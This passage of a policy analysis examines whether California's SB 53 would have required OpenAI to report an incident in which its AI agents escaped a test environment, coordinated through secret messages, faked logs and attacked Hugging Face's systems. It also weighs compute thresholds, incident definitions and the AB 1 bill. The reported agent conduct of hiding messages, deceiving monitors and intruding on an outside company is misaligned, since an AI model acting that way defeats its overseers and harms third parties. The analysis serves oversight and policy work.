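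Three of the four categories require actual harm. Loss of control is the closest match in ordinary language, but, like theft of model weights, it counts only if it causes death or injury, and nobody was killed or injured. The known losses at Hugging Face were also far too small to count as a catastrophe.

The remaining kind of reportable incident is a model deceiving its developer. It doesn't require an injury, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk.

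In July it was unclear whether the agents had deceived OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena noted that the agents might simply have used every available means to solve the task. The faked logs make deception much easier to establish, because they would mislead anyone monitoring the agents. But Snow gave his assessment about two weeks before the investigators published their finding about the logs.

Commentators disagree about whether the exception for tests covers OpenAI's evaluation. KQED says the law expressly excludes that kind of evaluation. Arnold and Llerena read the exception more narrowly, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking skill in a closed environment, not to provoke deception or an attack on a real company. Their reading fits the statute better, since the exception applies only to tests designed to elicit "this behavior". But a company could still cite the broader reading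 as a reason not to report.

The condition of increased catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena consider the intrusion too remote from an event that could kill dozens of people or cause a billion dollars in damage. One could argue the opposite, since the statute lists an unsupervised cyberattack as a type of catastrophe, and these agents carried out a small one unprompted. But the statute does not define how large an increase is "material". Suppose the intrusion led a company to raise its estimate of the yearly chance of a billion-dollar attack by its models from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 2,000. The estimated risk would be five times as high but still small, and lawyers could argue either way about whether the increase was material.

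### Knowing the answer before reporting

A developer can't tell whether it must report an incident until it knows whether its model acted deceptively and whether the event shows a greater risk of catastrophe. Those are among the main things the government would want to learn from the report. Arnold and Llerena compare this to the chicken and the egg, because companies need the results of an investigation before they have a duty to provide the information that would start one.

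If OpenAI discovered the incident by 21 July, a report would have been due by 5 August, weeks before the outside investigators published their evidence of faked logs. OpenAI could examine its own records sooner, but it would have been judging doubtful evidence about itself, and it had an interest in finding that it had no duty to report. If it decided the incident was not reportable, the state would have had trouble checking that decision because it would have received no report.

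A duty based on observable events, like the one in NHTSA's crash order, would avoid much of this. An AI law could require a report whenever a model enters an outside organisation's systems without permission. The developer would still have to notice the event but would not have to decide what the model had intended.

Arnold and Llerena would go further and require reports of any information likely to change officials' understanding of the risks. They suggest covering events that are unexpected, that indicate advanced abilities in fields such as biology and hacking, or that reveal failures of safety and security. Deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. This would cover more surprises than a list of known events, although deciding what is "unexpected" also requires judgement. A company that had come to expect its agents to escape could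 argue that another escape did not count as unexpected. The two lawyers therefore want an agency to have narrow rulemaking power to refine the categories and drop those that no longer add to officials' understanding.

California had better wording available when it passed its law. Under the July 2025 text of SB 53, a loss of control counted if it caused financial loss. An attack that Hugging Face had to stop and investigate probably caused some, so OpenAI would have found it much harder to argue that the July version did not apply. The enacted definition was less than a year old. Its weakness came from a concession to the bill's opponents rather than from advances in technology, and many people still regarded such escapes as hypothetical when the concession was made.

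State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both California bills, told Mission Local he believes SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the intrusion because it had several ways to trigger state action. Wiener was running for Congress and defending his own record. A stronger argument for SB 1047 is that its yearly outside audits might have exposed weak test environments before an attack, however the law defined an incident.

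### Two explanations for the gap

Sam McCandlish of Anthropic has given a different explanation, which he attributes to California's own review. He says the models fell outside the law because of its threshold of 10^26 operations. Both explanations could be true, because the deception category applies only to a frontier model. The table separates the two.

| Compute threshold | Definition of an incident | Would OpenAI have had to report? |
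|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | Current | Probably not |
| 10^25 | Current | Probably not, because nobody was hurt and the increase in catastrophic risk is disputed |
| 10^26 | Includes intrusions without injury | Only if at least one of the models took more than 10^26 operations to train |
| 10^25 | Includes intrusions without injury | Very probably |

Lowering the threshold would therefore not have been enough, but a wider definition might have been, depending on training figures that OpenAI keeps private. Its models were plausibly below the threshold. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) reported in October that outside analysts thought only a few models exceeded it, and Epoch AI's list, which ends in mid-2025, has no estimate above it for an OpenAI model.

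Remarks at the August hearing are harder to interpret. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee, said it was "no secret" that none of the frontier companies met the law's "thresholds" when it passed, and that it was unclear whether anyone was complying. Mission Local takes her to mean the thresholds for an incident report. If she meant training compute, she overlooked Grok 3, which had passed 10^26 operations seven months before Newsom signed the law. Snow's use of "threshold" is also ambiguous, but his office's later statement addresses which kinds of incident are reportable. This suggests that he meant the definition of a reportable incident.

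Newsom signed the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) on 18 September, asking for recommendations on at least four amendments to state law. One would update the definition of a critical safety incident to cover "a range of loss-of-control incidents", including those that large developers had recently reported. The other three concern on-site evaluators, independent verification of companies' reports and a "kill switch" for frontier models, and none of the four would change the compute threshold.

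The Government Operations Agency responded with its review, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, which the governor's office released on 18 November. The governor's summary lists expanded incident reporting and baseline standards for all AI companies among the main recommendations. It does not list a lower compute threshold, although standards that apply to every company would make that threshold less important. The bill that followed lowers the threshold to 10^25, which is consistent with McCandlish's account. But Mowshowitz writes that the December bills go further than the review in some places, so the bill doesn't establish what the review found to be at fault.

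McCandlish's explanation also supports Anthropic's case for a lower threshold. The evidence that the definition was a problem is stronger, because OpenAI could still have argued that none of the four categories applied even if both of its models had taken far more than 10^26 operations to train.

### From exposure to a bill

People inside and outside government identified the gap within weeks, but changing the law will take much longer. Times in the table run from 21 July, when OpenAI named its models.

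| Date | Step | Months since 21 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3 August 2026 | Hugging Face's chief executive calls for mandatory disclosure of hacks by AI agents | 0.4 |
| 10 August | State official tells the Assembly that the hack was not reportable | 0.7 |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | 1.0 |
| 18 September | Newsom orders recommendations | 1.9 |
| 18 November | Governor's office releases the review | 3.9 |
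| 7 December | Bauer-Kahan introduces AB 1 | 4.6 |
| 1 January 2028 | Usual start date for a law passed in 2027 | 17.4 |

OpenAI's request was a change of position. It had opposed SB 1047 and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. Now it wanted the law to "be amended to expand safeguards" (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that the change would require developers to monitor frontier models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, before release. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, mocked the company's account of its past support but welcomed the monitoring requirement. He said the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers.

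The company's definition of a serious incident was narrow, and an amendment that used it might miss the next serious incident even though it would cover the latest one. The definition would cover conduct that "could bypass a third party's security controls" and also compromise that party's confidential information. The word "could" helps, because it would include failed attempts. The Hugging Face intrusion fits easily, but the model that escaped its sandbox and posted to GitHub might not, because it may have put nobody's confidential information at risk. The same doubt applies to the agents that hijacked a German website in May, an incident Reuters later tied to OpenAI. Theft of OpenAI's own model weights would also fall outside the definition.

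OpenAI made its request in the final days of California's legislative session, and legislators left SB 53 unchanged. In September Newsom signed two other laws, one creating a voluntary system of state-approved verifiers and the other a registry of AI auditors. Neither law requires developers to undergo an audit (Moses, 2026, *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*).

Four outside experts advised on the November review, including Gillian Hadfield, who had helped devise the market for private regulators described earlier, and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy. Besides wider incident reporting, the review recommended independent testing at every stage of a model's development and use, and letting the state shut down dangerous models in an emergency. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on legislation in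 January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1 on the first day of the new session. *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), her official page for the bill, lists two advocacy groups, Encode AI and Secure AI Project, as co-sponsors. Washenko (2026) reports in *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* that the bill would cover more companies than SB 53 and extend the rules to model development. Mowshowitz summarises it as SB 53 with evaluators inside the companies, real enforcement and a lower threshold. He strongly endorses it but expects legislators to fix some technical problems. Two of its sections deal with critical safety incidents. For a case like Hugging Face, how well they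 define that term will matter more than lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 operations.

Efficiency gains would also make a compute threshold less accurate over time. At the central rate, by January 2028 a given ability would need about a fifth of the compute it needed at the time of the intrusion. A definition based on what a model did would not have this problem.

Legislators could shorten the wait by passing AB 1 as an urgency measure. In the meantime, New York's law and the first parts of Illinois's take effect in January 2027, using the same definition that failed in California.

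After the hack, a spokesperson for Newsom told Mission Local that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had taken the opposite view in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (November 2025), warning that the law "lacks updateability" because its yearly reviews are only advisory. The group was arguing against copying SB 53 at the federal level, and it acknowledged that California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year. California responded quickly by legislative standards, but the ordinary timetable still adds more than a year.

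The updating power that legislators removed from SB 53 in 2025 would not have helped much here, because it could change only which developers were covered, not which incidents they had to report.

### What a report would have contained

Even if OpenAI had been obliged to report, SB 53's short incident form would have required little information. Arnold and Llerena list many questions that such a report could leave unanswered. The table compares some of these questions with what outsiders later learned from OpenAI's voluntary disclosures and the investigation by METR and Redwood Research.

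| Question | Required in an SB 53 report? | What outsiders learned |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agents do? | A short description | Coordination through secret messages, faked logs and an attack by about 700 agents |
| When did the company first see warning signs? | No | OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May |
| How effective were its safeguards? | No | Investigators agreed not to examine this |
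| How well did it investigate and fix the problem? | No | Investigators agreed not to examine this |

The voluntary investigation therefore produced more detail about the agents than a legal report would have, but it left out OpenAI's own performance. OpenAI also limited it to the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, which began well after the first warning signs. Members of Congress asked the company for key records with little success. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, which may get further.

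Relying on voluntary disclosure also penalises openness, because a company that describes its failures attracts more scrutiny than one that keeps quiet. In July KQED noted that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed escapes, which did not mean other developers had none. By November the governor's office was referring to dozens of recent incidents across the industry.

Arnold and Llerena would let agencies specify what reports must contain and investigate serious events afterwards, since officials often cannot know in advance which details they will need. To limit the burden, a company dealing with an emergency could first send a simple notice and provide a full report later. Less urgent information could go into periodic reports. They also warn against tying a reporting duty to a risk assessment that has no minimum requirements, because a company could then avoid reporting by doing less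 assessment.

The two lawyers think many events like the Hugging Face breach could have relaxed deadlines. That seems right for the full report but not for the first notice, because other companies may have the same weakness that the agents exploited, and the lawyers themselves want governments to be able to warn vulnerable businesses.

### Who could have acted on it

The statute, in Counsel Stack's copy, allows but does not require California's Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general to share incident reports with the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. Either must first strongly consider trade secrets and security. Arnold and Llerena are more worried about assessments of companies' internal use of AI, which some state laws restrict agencies from sharing. They single out Illinois. Those assessments may be the best source of early information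 on national security risks, which states often lack the expertise to handle.

Foreign regulators could help too. Article 78(5) of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission share confidential information with countries that have signed suitable agreements. American officials might learn from the Commission about an incident at an American company if European law required the company to report it and the United States had signed such an agreement.

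Someone must also decide which reports deserve attention. *Trust but Verify* counts this sorting among the early choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years. The office would need staff who could tell a harmless sandbox error from the start of a coordinated escape.

If the law had required a notice within 15 days of the irregular activity in May, the state would have received it by mid-June, about a month before Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Officials could then have asked OpenAI what it had found and alerted federal agencies, but SB 53 gave them no power to make OpenAI stop the tests.
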